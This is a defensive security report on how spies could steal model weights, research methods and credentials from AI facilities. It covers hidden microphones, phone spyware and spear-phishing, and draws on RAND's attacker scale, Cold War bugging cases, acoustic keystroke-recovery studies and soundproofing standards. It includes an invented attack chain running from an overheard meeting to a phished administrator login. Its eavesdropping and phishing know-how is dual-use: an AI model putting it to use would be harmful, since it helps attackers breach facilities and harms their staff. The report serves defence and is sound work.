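# Protecting AI facilities from hidden microphones, phone spyware and targeted phishing

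## What spies could want from an AI facility, and three ways to get it

An AI facility is a data centre that trains or runs AI models, together with the offices from which its staff design and operate it. Fences, guards and firewalls protect the machines, but a spy who cannot get past the firewall may get further by targeting the staff, who talk in meeting rooms, carry phones and answer email. One way to do this is with a bug, a hidden device that picks up sound and stores or transmits it. Another is phone spyware, software that secretly gives an outsider the phone's data and often access to its microphone, camera and location. The third is spear-phishing, which uses a deceptive message written for one person or a few to obtain a login or install software. How much each method threatens a facility depends on what the spy is after, because the things worth stealing differ enormously in size.

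### What there is to steal

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). These figures are for an earlier generation of models, but they show why theft is tempting, since a thief with the weights pays to run the model but not to train it.

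Spies could also want research methods, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's extension of the earlier work, covers these methods. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method, but to a thief who has them it can be worth more than any one set of weights, because it can be used in every model they train afterwards. Experts at RAND's workshop said that some of the most important ideas in the field could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

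A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, code, key or badge. Spies want credentials for the access they give, and some give far more than others. RAND's interviewees described people in operations teams and legal departments who hold "break glass" access, meaning emergency rights that can extend to all the relevant encryption keys. RAND is particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses many of the other defences and some of the departments know little about technology. A security team that watches only its leading researchers would miss the operations and legal staff who hold it.

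Spies could also want plans, building layouts and staff routines, to learn where to go, when, and whose name to use. RAND gives an example from outside AI, in which a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street in 2017. It contained details of security patrols, camera locations and the plans for protecting the Queen. The equivalents at an AI facility would be a floor plan, a shift roster, a maintenance date or the name of the engineer on call. People say most of these aloud during an ordinary day.

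### RAND's list of routes and scale of attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, searched the literature, and drew up 38 routes ("attack vectors") by which someone could steal model weights. A route made the list if RAND found evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that had never become public. The 38 fall into nine categories:

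- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- "nontrivial" access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and planted job candidates

Bugs belong under nontrivial access, where RAND lists "eavesdropping and wiretaps". The same category includes side-channel attacks, which exploit information leaked through a machine's sound, power use, radio emissions or timing, and attacks on air-gapped computers, which have no network connection to the outside world. Phone spyware belongs under unauthorised code, because it usually gets in through a flaw in the phone's software. The most valuable flaw is a zero-day, one that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. The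 most worrying use of a zero-day is a zero-click attack, which takes over a device without any action by its user. Spear-phishing, the targeted form of what RAND calls social engineering, belongs under compromised credentials.

The experts gave RAND similar estimates of what attackers can do in the digital categories, which cover both software flaws and social engineering, although they disagreed about how many zero-days the best-equipped states have. Their answers varied widely on nontrivial access, the category that includes microphones. RAND's assessment of phishing therefore deserves more confidence than its assessment of eavesdropping.

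RAND also sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to withstand attackers in that class.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical cases | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
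| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer means but real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
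| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Standard operations of leading intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years of work, skills years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

The levels are cumulative, and RAND generally puts a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks. SL2 includes hardware security keys for sensitive logins. SL3 adds routine searches of the premises for unauthorised devices. The specialist version of these searches is the technical sweep, officially called technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM), in which a trained team checks a room for bugs and other hidden devices. SL4 adds protection of the weight storage against eavesdropping. It also bans unauthorised devices, which can include any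 personal electronic device, meaning a phone, watch, earbud, tablet or similar item that belongs to a person and can record, store or transmit. SL5 requires protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence, which it keeps in specially approved rooms or buildings called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unachievable for the time being and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

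RAND offers the scale's benchmarks for calibration and says they are not a compliance standard. It also warns that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another, so excellent protection against phishing does not protect a facility against hidden microphones.

### Why a microphone cannot carry off a model

A simple calculation separates what a bug can steal from what it cannot. Take a model with 70 billion parameters (a parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte, or 8 bits, each:

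70 × 10⁹ × 8 = 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits

A hidden device that leaks data at 5 kilobits per second would need 1.12 × 10⁸ seconds, or about three and a half years, to send the whole model. At 16 kilobits per second, assumed here to be enough for clear speech, it would need 3.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 1.1 years. The device would have to run continuously and undetected all that time. Leading models are also larger than this 70-billion-parameter example. RAND put their weights in the terabytes already in 2024, and a single terabyte would take almost 16 years at 16 kilobits per second.

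Speech is tiny by comparison. An hour of it at 16 kilobits per second is 7.2 megabytes. A password is a few hundred bits at most, and even the slower channel could send a 256-bit encryption key in about a twentieth of a second.

A password matters because it can open a fast connection. Over an ordinary network link of 100 megabits per second, transferring the same 70-billion-parameter model takes 5,600 seconds, a little over an hour and a half. An attacker who wants the weights would therefore use a microphone to learn how to get into the network, rather than to transmit the weights themselves. RAND similarly reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak full weights through a side channel, but that a side channel can leak the key that decrypts them.

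Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the transmission times, which changes little. A bug with a mobile-network transmitter could send far faster than 16 kilobits per second, but it can only send the sound it picks up, and model weights are not spoken aloud. The arithmetic above does not rule out theft through a tap on a network cable, however. RAND's entry on eavesdropping also covers wiretaps and includes the capture of weights in transit among the possibilities.

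It does not protect research methods either. A spy who wants an idea that a researcher can explain in five minutes can steal it by recording the explanation, with no further break-in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat audio and visual surveillance as only one step in a much more complicated operation to steal weights, but as a high-priority threat in its own right to research methods. If staff train models in one building and discuss them in offices elsewhere, the offices may well need the strictest sound protection.

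### From an overheard name to an administrator's login

Success with one of the three routes can help an attacker use the others. In an invented case, an attacker wants the weights of an unreleased model and starts with no access or inside information.

1. **A name in a meeting.** A microphone in an office meeting room picks up the internal name of a project and the first name of the administrator who will move its files the following week. A phone on the table would do as well, if spyware controls it. A technical sweep could break the chain here, as could a soundproofed room or a rule that phones stay outside.
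2. **A person behind the name.** The attacker matches the first name to a real employee through public profiles and conference pages. The company can make this harder by publishing less about who does what. It is a weak barrier, since a determined attacker needs only one careless page.
3. **A believable message.** The administrator receives a message about the project, in the right week, apparently from a colleague. Email filters may catch it. So may the habit of confirming any unusual request through a number or channel that the administrator already knows.
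4. **The login.** The administrator signs in on an imitation of the company's login page and hands over a password and a one-time code. The attacker uses them at once on the real site and obtains a session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in; a thief who has it may not need the password again. A passkey would stop the attack at this point. It is a login key held on a device, it answers only to the genuine website, and so the imitation page gets nothing from it.
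5. **The copy.** Logged in as the administrator, the attacker tries to download the weights. A rule that a second person must approve such access can still prevent it, and so can an interface that never releases the full weights, a hard limit on outgoing data, or an alert that somebody reads in time.

The sweep at step 1 has to find every microphone before the meeting, whereas the passkey at step 4 works even when the attacker has heard everything and written a perfect message. That is a reason to spend limited money on logins before sweeps, at least where the weights are the main worry. But the passkey does not protect anything the microphone has already recorded, and it helps only if attackers have no easier way in. RAND's list includes such routes, for example the procedure for employees who have forgotten a password or lost a security key.

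The later steps of the chain have precedents outside AI. RAND cites the 2022 breach of the ride-hailing company Uber, in which the attacker used spear-phishing, got past a second login check in an authentication app through social engineering, and then used the stolen credentials to reach a security console and run code on more machines. There seems to be no publicly documented case of the first step, in which a hidden microphone picks up information for a phishing attack on an AI facility.

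### How thin the public record is

Very little is publicly known about espionage against AI facilities by any route. Apart from the disputed NICKNAME findings about iPhones and the TA419 phishing campaign, the discussion relies heavily on one alarming report and one criminal case, neither of which includes a publicly confirmed use of a hidden microphone.

The report is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI. The public version has redactions, whose lengths the firm randomised so that readers could not guess the missing text. Its best-known claim, that all of today's AI data centres are vulnerable to Chinese espionage, reached a wide audience through Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The Harris brothers worked on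 the report for a year. They toured a leading US technology company's data centre with former special forces soldiers who specialise in cyberespionage, and spoke to national security officials, data centre operators and former insiders.

From those conversations they learned of an attack on a top US company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property, and of a failed attack that would have taken a similar site offline for months. A former OpenAI researcher told them of two weaknesses that would let a state steal model weights, one of which went unfixed for months after someone reported it on the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that the claims "appear outdated" and did not reflect its current security.

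This account is hard to use because it gives no victim, date or method for the theft, so a defender cannot tell whether a bug, a phone, an email or a bribed technician made it possible. A visit to one site and a set of interviews that outsiders cannot check are also thin evidence for a conclusion about "every data centre". However, *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, similarly concludes that the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and RAND's doubts about SL5 are consistent with that. In all three, "vulnerable" means that a capable state could probably get in. The Gladstone report offers only a single anonymous case as evidence that one already has.

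The criminal case is much better documented. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential material about its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023, and downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company. The files covered Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into one machine, and a custom networking component. A 2025 indictment alleged that he took more than 1,000 files; according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors at the trial said more than 500. Meanwhile, Ding was promoting his own start-up in China, and had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

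On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven economic espionage counts against Ding, whose case people often cite as proof of Chinese state espionage against AI companies. A San Francisco jury had convicted Ding in January on those counts and on seven of trade secret theft, and the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said the theft was for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's reasoning that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding intended to give anyone in the government the secrets.

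The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, and to two years of supervised release. By 19 October, Ding was appealing and the US State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The best-documented theft from an AI company required no hidden microphone, spyware or phishing, because Ding already had the access those methods are used to get. On RAND's scale he is an OC3 attacker, an insider, whom a facility that has reached only SL2 is not expected to stop. He took design knowledge and, as far as has been reported, no model weights. The badge is the most useful detail for defenders because it shows that an entry log is weak evidence of who walked through the door.

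There have probably been more attacks than are publicly known. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by such groups also go undiscovered for years.

That is a good argument against treating an empty record as evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that attacks on AI facilities are common, because it gives the proportion of operations that become public and not the number of operations. Suppose, for illustration, that one operation in twenty becomes public. If spies had run ten operations with hidden microphones against AI facilities, the chance that none had surfaced would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they had run none, the chance would be 100%, so an empty record fits both cases fairly well. With fifty operations, the chance falls to about 8%. An empty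 record is therefore some evidence against very large numbers, but only if one in twenty is roughly right, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies can check that. The experts were also speaking about targets of every kind, and AI facilities may attract more attention than the average target or, until recently, may have attracted less.

RAND's feasibility scores estimate whether a single operation by a given class of attacker could succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. A high score is a good reason to block that method of attack, but it doesn't show how often anyone has used it.

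## What a hidden microphone can pick up

Nobody has publicly documented a hidden microphone in an AI facility, so the evidence on what one could do there comes mainly from Cold War embassies and from university experiments on laptops and servers. The embassy cases are the better guide to how long a device can stay hidden, and the experiments to what it could hear, although most of the experiments took place in conditions that made listening easier.

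### How a bug works and what gives it away

In most microphones, sound moves a thin membrane back and forth, and electronics turn the movement into an electrical signal. A hidden microphone then has to store that signal or send it out, and it usually needs power to do either. Whether it stores or sends the signal, and how it is powered, determine how long it can work and how somebody might find it.

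| Design | What limits its life | What can give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder with a battery | The battery, and the need to come back for the recording | A physical search, or the person who returns for it |
| Radio transmitter with a battery | The battery, which constant transmission drains quickly | The radio signal, while the device is sending |
| Radio transmitter on mains power | The life of the equipment that hides it | The radio signal, and the altered wiring |
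| Microphone on a cable | Very little, since the cable can supply power | The cable, which leads to the listener |
| Transmitter using invisible light | The power supply, and a clear line of sight to the listener | The light beam; a radio receiver finds nothing |
| Passive reflector, powered by an outside radio beam | Almost nothing, but the listener must stay nearby | The beam, while it is on |

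Power usually limits a hidden microphone more than storage does. A full year of continuous sound at 16 kilobits per second takes up about 63 gigabytes, which fits on one memory card. A battery that can run a transmitter for 50 hours would last up to 1,000 hours if the device stored the sound and transmitted only a twentieth of the time, less whatever the microphone and memory use. Transmitting in short bursts also gives a searcher less time to detect the signal. However, the sound arrives later, which matters little to a spy who wants research ideas but makes a one-time login code worthless.

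A staff member's phone escapes most of these limits, since its owner charges it every day and nobody finds it odd that it transmits.

### The carved seal in the ambassador's office

Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow, Averell Harriman, a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), dates the gift to 4 August 1945; ClearanceJobs' *The Thing* (2022) puts it a year later. The carving passed a routine X-ray check, and Harriman hung it in his office at Spaso House, the ambassador's residence.

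The microphone inside had no battery and no wires. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of spy equipment, describes it as a resonant cavity microphone, meaning a hollow chamber that responds strongly to radio waves of a particular frequency. Voices in the room moved a membrane in the chamber, which changed how the chamber responded to radio waves. According to NSA's *Cold War* (2021), the Soviets beamed the waves into the office from a van parked outside and recovered the speech from the changes. When the beam was off, the bug emitted no signal and was almost impossible to detect.

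Hackaday's *Theremin’s Bug* (2015) reports that the first clue came by accident, when British listeners near the embassy heard American voices on their radios although no Americans were transmitting. Repeated sweeps then found nothing. In September 1952 Joseph Bezjian, a State Department technical security officer, located the device; NSA's *"The Thing" and I* also credits the embassy's personnel officer, Sam Janey. George Kennan, the ambassador by then, recalled in his memoirs that he dictated aloud while the technicians searched, which gave the eavesdroppers a reason to keep the beam on.

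Seven years passed between the gift and the discovery, but Maneki counts only six years of eavesdropping, possibly because the carving took a roundabout route to the residence. What the Soviets learned in that time is unclear, and the CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal* calls the damage difficult to determine.

The case is a strong warning against trusting one clean sweep, because the result depended on whether someone outside had switched on a transmitter that day. It is less useful for predicting what an AI company will face, because the Soviets controlled the streets around the embassy and could park a van there for years. A foreign intelligence service working abroad would need a nearby building or vehicle that nobody questioned.

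### The typewriters of Project GUNMAN

Three decades later, a friendly government warned the Americans that it had found a sophisticated Soviet bug in its own embassy equipment. Crypto Museum identifies that government as France, which found the device in a teleprinter at its Moscow embassy in January 1983. Maneki reports that the NSA learned of it that August and drew up a plan, later named Project GUNMAN, to replace the electronic equipment at the American embassy in Moscow and examine the old machines in the United States.

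President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984. The NSA told so few people that the ambassador learned of it from a handwritten note. In May the agency shipped about ten tons of replacement equipment to Moscow, in sealed bags and crates with microscopic markings on the staples. About 25 people in Maryland then inspected and X-rayed the old equipment that came back.

On 23 July 1984 a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits inside a metal bar that ran along its length. The search turned up 16 altered typewriters, 13 in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate.

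These devices detected movement rather than sound. A Selectric prints with a ball that turns to the right character, and metal arms control how it turns. The Soviets had fitted arms with magnets in their tips, and a sensor in the bar picked up the arms' movements. The device turned each movement into a four-bit code, stored eight of these and sent them to a nearby listening post in a short radio burst. Four bits can distinguish only 16 patterns, so the listeners had to work out some characters from probability. The sensor also missed spaces, backspaces and hyphens, because the ball does not move for them.

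The first of these typewriters had reached Moscow in October 1976, almost eight years before the discovery. Maneki gives several reasons why American inspectors missed them:

- The bursts were too short for the inspectors' equipment, much of which dated from the 1950s.
- The Soviets could switch the devices off by remote control when an inspection team was in the area.
- The signals sat in the same frequency band as Soviet television stations.
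- A technician did examine typewriters in 1978, but X-rayed only the motor and power parts. The bugs of that time ran on batteries, so those parts were unaltered.
- Inspectors found an antenna in the embassy chimney the same year, and nobody worked out what it was for.

Later versions drew mains power instead of relying on batteries, but this required a modified power switch. A coil on one of these switches led to the first discovery.

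NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install a device in half an hour. The Soviets probably did this while their customs officers had the typewriters, on the way to the embassy. The FBI could not establish who had used the machines and where, partly because the State Department destroyed its records every two years. At an AI facility, the equivalent would be a keyboard or conference phone altered before delivery. A search for radio signals could miss it for the same reasons, and without an inventory nobody could later determine which conversations or documents it had exposed.

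### Speech in a server hall and in a meeting room

Whether a bug can pick up speech depends mostly on how loud the voice is at the microphone compared with other sounds. Normal speech measures about 60 decibels at one metre. In open space the level drops by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so it is about 48 decibels at four metres. Noise that fills the room is roughly as loud wherever the microphone is.

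The table subtracts the background noise level from the speech level. The 35 decibels for a quiet room was measured in the quieter tests in *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text* (Okada, Ito and colleagues, 2026). The other background levels are assumed round numbers, which a facility should replace with its own measurements.

| Place | Background noise | Speech minus noise at 1 m | Speech minus noise at 4 m |
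|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet meeting room or home study | 35 dB | +25 dB | +13 dB |
| Control room with equipment running | 50 dB | +10 dB | −2 dB |
| Car at motorway speed | 70 dB | −10 dB | – |
| Server hall | 85 dB | −25 dB | −37 dB |

At −25 decibels, the noise carries about 300 times as much power as the voice. Moving the microphone from one metre away to ten centimetres gains 20 decibels, which still leaves the voice weaker than the fans. A bug in the hall would therefore pick up little except what people shout close to it. Filtering can help because fan noise is steadier than speech, but there is a lot of noise to remove.

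A meeting room, by contrast, is easy to record in. Even four metres from the microphone, a voice is well above the background noise, and echoes from hard walls keep it louder than it would be in open space. Recording is about as easy in a parked car or a home study, which the company doesn't control.

In the server hall, a headset can pick up conversations that a bug on the wall would miss. Its microphone sits about three centimetres from the mouth, which adds some 30 decibels to the voice and raises it above the noise. An attacker who controlled a technician's headset, or the phone it connects to, could hear those conversations.

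### Typing

Keys on the same keyboard sound slightly different from one another because each sits in a different place and makes the case vibrate differently. Software trained on enough labelled recordings can tell them apart.

The best-known modern test is by Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad (2023), in *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards*. They pressed each of the 36 letter and digit keys on a MacBook Pro 25 times and recorded the sound with an iPhone placed 17 centimetres away. They converted the sound of each press into an image of its frequencies over time and trained an image-recognition network on these images. The network identified the right key in 95% of 180 test presses. With recordings made through Zoom with the laptop's own microphone, its accuracy was 93%.

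Those figures are a limited guide to how well the attack would work on real typing. The training and test presses came from the same laptop in the same position, so a real attacker would first need labelled recordings of the victim's keyboard. Pressing one key 25 times in a row is also much more uniform than typing an email. The test did not include the Shift key, which most strong passwords need.

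*DECKER* (Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise keystrokes from sound on an unfamiliar keyboard, using recordings of 53 people on 37 laptop keyboards. Four standard models scored between 88% and 95% on keyboards they had trained on but between 48% and 58% on new ones, because they had largely learned the sound of particular keyboards. The paper's own method filters out some of each keyboard's characteristic sound and penalises the model in training if its output still reveals which keyboard was recorded. It scored 98.9% on familiar keyboards and 81.3% on new ones.

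For a password the attacker needs every character. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all 12 characters of a password right at the first attempt is the accuracy per key raised to the twelfth power:

| Test | Accuracy per key | Chance of a whole 12-character password |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison and colleagues, same laptop | 95% | 54% |
| *DECKER*, unfamiliar keyboard | 81.3% | 8% |
| Best single standard model, unfamiliar keyboard | 58.1% | 0.15% |

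An attacker can also try the second and third most likely keys at each position. This helps little against a login page that locks after a few failures, but it can be enough to open a stolen encrypted file, where nothing limits the number of guesses.

Ordinary text is easier to recover, because a language model can correct the mistakes. Maurya and colleagues report that GPT-4 raised the share of perfectly recovered sentences from 42.6% to 72.8%. The errors presumably cluster, with some recordings almost perfect and others very poor. If errors were independent, 81.3% accuracy per key would leave 42.6% of sentences intact before correction only if the sentences averaged about four characters. The researchers also knew when each key was pressed, because the recording software logged it. When they randomly shifted those times by up to 30 milliseconds, accuracy per key fell to just under 70%.

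Language models do little to help recover typed text from sound when that text isn't language. Using the same recordings, Maurya (2026) found in *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* that language models raised exact recovery by 8 to 12 percentage points for the kind of passwords people invent, but by no more than 2 to 3 points for random ones. A password manager that fills in a random password is safer still, because nobody types it.

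The July 2026 test by Okada and colleagues comes closest to what a spy would face, because it needs no labelled recordings from the victim's keyboard. Their software groups similar-sounding keystrokes. A language model then works out which letter each group probably stands for, as in solving a substitution cipher, and the program repeats the process as its guesses improve.

The method was tested on four laptops with three business-style emails of about 430 characters. With a phone beside the laptop, 150 keystrokes were enough for an average score of 0.941, where 1 means a perfect copy, so about six characters in a hundred needed correcting. At the typing speed in the later recordings, 150 keystrokes take less than a minute. With only 100 keystrokes the score was 0.442, so the method fails below a fairly sharp threshold.

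They then moved the listener further away:

- **On the same desk, three metres off.** A contact microphone, which picks up vibration in a solid surface, gave scores of about 0.9 or more on all four laptops after 200 keystrokes.
- **Behind a wall.** The same microphone on the other side of the wall needed 150 to 250 keystrokes, with the victim's desk standing close to the wall.
- **In an online meeting.** Another participant in a Google Meet, Teams or Zoom call generally needed 200 to 250 keystrokes. The researchers had turned noise suppression off, and strong suppression can weaken the sound of keys considerably.

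Recording through the desk worked until the researchers played 60 decibels of babbling voices, and the meeting recordings were similarly robust. Recording through the wall became unreliable at only 40 to 50 decibels, roughly the noise level of a working office. Some of the work was manual, since the researchers could correct the detected keystrokes by hand and identified one press of the space bar by ear. The method targets English text and does not attempt random passwords or card numbers.

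These results show that the sound of typing can leak information from an AI facility, especially the contents of messages and documents, when people type in quiet offices or on calls. They are weaker evidence of a threat to well-chosen passwords, and nobody in these tests tried to isolate the sound of one keyboard in a server hall.

### Computers and cooling fans

Computers make sounds that depend on what they are calculating. Components that regulate the processor's power vibrate slightly as its workload changes, often at a pitch near or above the limit of human hearing.

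In *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* (2013), Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer stole an encryption key by recording the sound of a laptop. They sent the laptop specially constructed encrypted messages, which its email software decrypted automatically. Each message made the processor behave differently depending on the next unknown bit of the secret key, and a microphone could pick up the difference. They worked through the bits one by one and recovered a full 4,096-bit key within an hour. A mobile phone next to the laptop was good enough, and a more sensitive microphone worked from four metres.

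The attack worked on real laptops running GnuPG, a widely used program, but it depended on making the machine decrypt messages the attacker chose. GnuPG's developers changed the program so that such messages no longer produced a useful pattern. Fan noise alone would not have stopped the attack, because much of it lies at lower frequencies that a filter can remove. No one appears to have publicly reported a comparable extraction from a rack of AI servers. As Harrison and colleagues point out, the draft of FIPS 140-3, a US security standard for encryption equipment, did not count sound as a side channel, so certification to that standard offers little reassurance against attacks that use sound.

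Fan noise reveals much cruder information, namely how hard the nearby servers are working. Mohammad Islam and colleagues exploited this in *Why Some Like It Loud* (2018), a study of data centres where several customers share one building and one power supply. Operators often sell more power capacity than they have because they assume that customers will not all peak together. A malicious customer could cause an outage by drawing extra power when the neighbours are busiest, and could use fan noise to tell when that is.

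The researchers put microphones on the attacker's own servers. Busier servers run hotter, so their fans spin faster and make more noise. Software filtered out the sound of the air conditioning, separated the remaining noise into its likely sources, and estimated when the neighbours' load was high. In simulations and in experiments in a working data centre environment, this method detected more than half of the moments when an attack could succeed.

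This kind of eavesdropping threatens availability, and perhaps the secrecy of when a neighbour runs a large training job, but it does not leak model weights. A company that occupies a whole building mostly avoids this risk. One that rents space in a shared hall cannot rely on a rule against bugs, because the microphones are inside equipment that the other customer is entitled to install.

### Listening without planting a microphone

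Even without a planted microphone, a room can leak sound through a device that is already there or a surface that vibrates. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 show how.

**Radio leakage from digital microphones.** Many laptops and smart speakers contain microphones that send sound to the processor as a rapid stream of pulses. *Sound of Interference* (Onishi et al., 2025) reports that these pulses also radiate weak radio signals, from which an ordinary FM receiver can recover the sound. The researchers recognised spoken digits with up to 94.2% accuracy from two metres away, with a 25-centimetre concrete wall between the antenna and the laptop. The lowest error rate for whole English sentences was 14%. An antenna made of copper tape worked about as well as a proper one. The attack requires no software on the laptop, but the microphone must be running. The devices were ordinary commercial products,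 but the researchers arranged the tests themselves. Because two metres is a short distance, the attack is mainly a concern where someone else controls the neighbouring room.

**Computer mice.** *Mic-E-Mouse* (2025) used the sensor in a high-performance optical mouse to pick up a desk's vibrations while someone spoke. Speech recognition accuracy was roughly 42% to 61% under controlled conditions. The mouse has to be on the surface that the speech vibrates, and the attacker needs software on the computer to collect the mouse's data. An attacker with that much access may well be able to steal other information more easily.

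**Radio tags.** *RadKey (2026)* uses a small hidden tag near a keyboard instead of a microphone. The tag reflects radio waves, which let a listener infer keystrokes through a wall. As with the Great Seal bug, the reflector sits in the room while the radio equipment stays outside, so someone still has to get the tag into the room.

**Optical fibre.** Sound bends a glass fibre slightly, which changes the light inside it. *Hiding an Ear in Plain Sight* (2026) describes how someone with access to one end of a building's telecom fibre could use commercial sensing equipment to pick up sound near the other end. Bare fibre responds poorly to voices in the air, so the researchers added a structure near the speaker to strengthen the effect. Cables already in the walls are therefore less of a threat, but an unexplained coil or box on a fibre line in a meeting room is worth investigating.

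There appears to be no public record of spies using any of these four methods. The microphone leakage deserves the most attention from an AI facility because an attacker does not need to plant an object or compromise a computer, and almost every meeting room has a laptop.

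## Searching rooms for hidden microphones and keeping sound in

No company can search a whole office building well, so a defender starts by choosing the few rooms where staff may talk about secrets. The defender then builds walls that keep sound in, controls who and what enters, and only then searches the rooms. Searches come last because finding no microphones offers little assurance if anyone can walk into the room the next morning.

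### Choosing the rooms

It is more important to search the meeting rooms where researchers explain their methods and the offices where administrators discuss keys, schedules and emergency access than the server hall, where fans drown out most speech.

The most detailed public model is the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). It turns Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US government's policy on these facilities, into building instructions. Its acoustic rules apply only where people hold discussions, so an area for silent work or storage needs no soundproofing. An AI company can do the same and spend its money on a few good rooms instead of many mediocre ones, provided staff keep sensitive talk inside them.

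The best room has the company's own space on every side, including above and below. The specification treats the identity of the neighbours as critical information. It also allows a fence or guarded zone around the room instead of other sound protection, if it keeps outsiders too far away to listen. Distance helps against radio leakage from laptop microphones too.

### Sound ratings, walls and doors

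Builders rate a wall by its Sound Transmission Class (STC), a single number that summarises laboratory measurements of how much the wall weakens sound at different pitches. For speech it is roughly the reduction in decibels. ICD 705 construction uses two grades:

| | Sound Group 3 | Sound Group 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Ordinary discussion rooms | Rooms with amplified speech, such as video-conference rooms |
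| Minimum STC | 45 | 50 |
| Minimum result in the finished room (Noise Isolation Class) | 40 | 45 |
| What a person outside hears | Loud speech, faintly and without understanding it | Very loud sounds, faintly or not at all |

An STC 45 wall reduces a loud voice from 75 decibels to about 30, which is below the background noise of even a quiet office. Because many meetings at AI companies include a video call, Sound Group 4 is probably the right grade for most of their sensitive rooms.

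These values seem to be current. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's 2021 edition changed a different chapter, and *Secure Design* (2026), a brochure from the architecture firm Emersion Design, still uses the same two groups.

However, the ratings describe what an unaided human ear can hear. The specification states that its acoustic chapter is "not intended to protect against deliberate technical interception". A spy can put a contact microphone on the far side of the wall and use software to remove some of the noise. Soundproofing therefore stops a passer-by or a colleague without clearance from overhearing, and makes a spy's work harder, but it does not protect against a bug in the room.

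The specification's main building rules are:

- **Walls.** The suggested wall has three layers of 16-millimetre plasterboard, one on the outside and two on the inside with staggered joints, and 89 millimetres of sound-absorbing fill between them. It runs from the true floor to the true ceiling, with sealant at both ends. A wall that stops at a suspended ceiling lets sound pass over the top. Floors and ceilings must match the walls.
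- **Doors.** A wooden door needs a solid core 44 millimetres thick. Every door closes automatically and meets the room's acoustic grade together with its frame. Where practical, a small lobby behind the entrance adds a second barrier.
- **Windows.** The fewer the better, especially on the ground floor. They must not open, and must block both sight and sound.
- **Ducts.** Air ducts carry voices well, so they need acoustic treatment, for example a lined duct with a Z-shaped bend. Openings larger than about 620 square centimetres generally also need bars, with a hatch through which inspectors can check them. The bars keep out people, not sound.
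- **Pipes and cables.** Power and signal lines run along the surface of the wall, because each hole or recessed socket weakens it.

The RCMP, Canada's federal police, warns that a room does not necessarily have the same STC rating as its walls, contrary to common belief. For example, a wall of ten square metres that reduces sound by 50 decibels lets through one part in 100,000 of the sound power. A one-millimetre slit under a 90-centimetre door has an area of nine square centimetres, or nine parts in 100,000 of the wall's area. If sound passes freely through the slit, the total rises to ten parts in 100,000 and the reduction falls to 40 decibels, a loss greater than the difference between the two sound groups.

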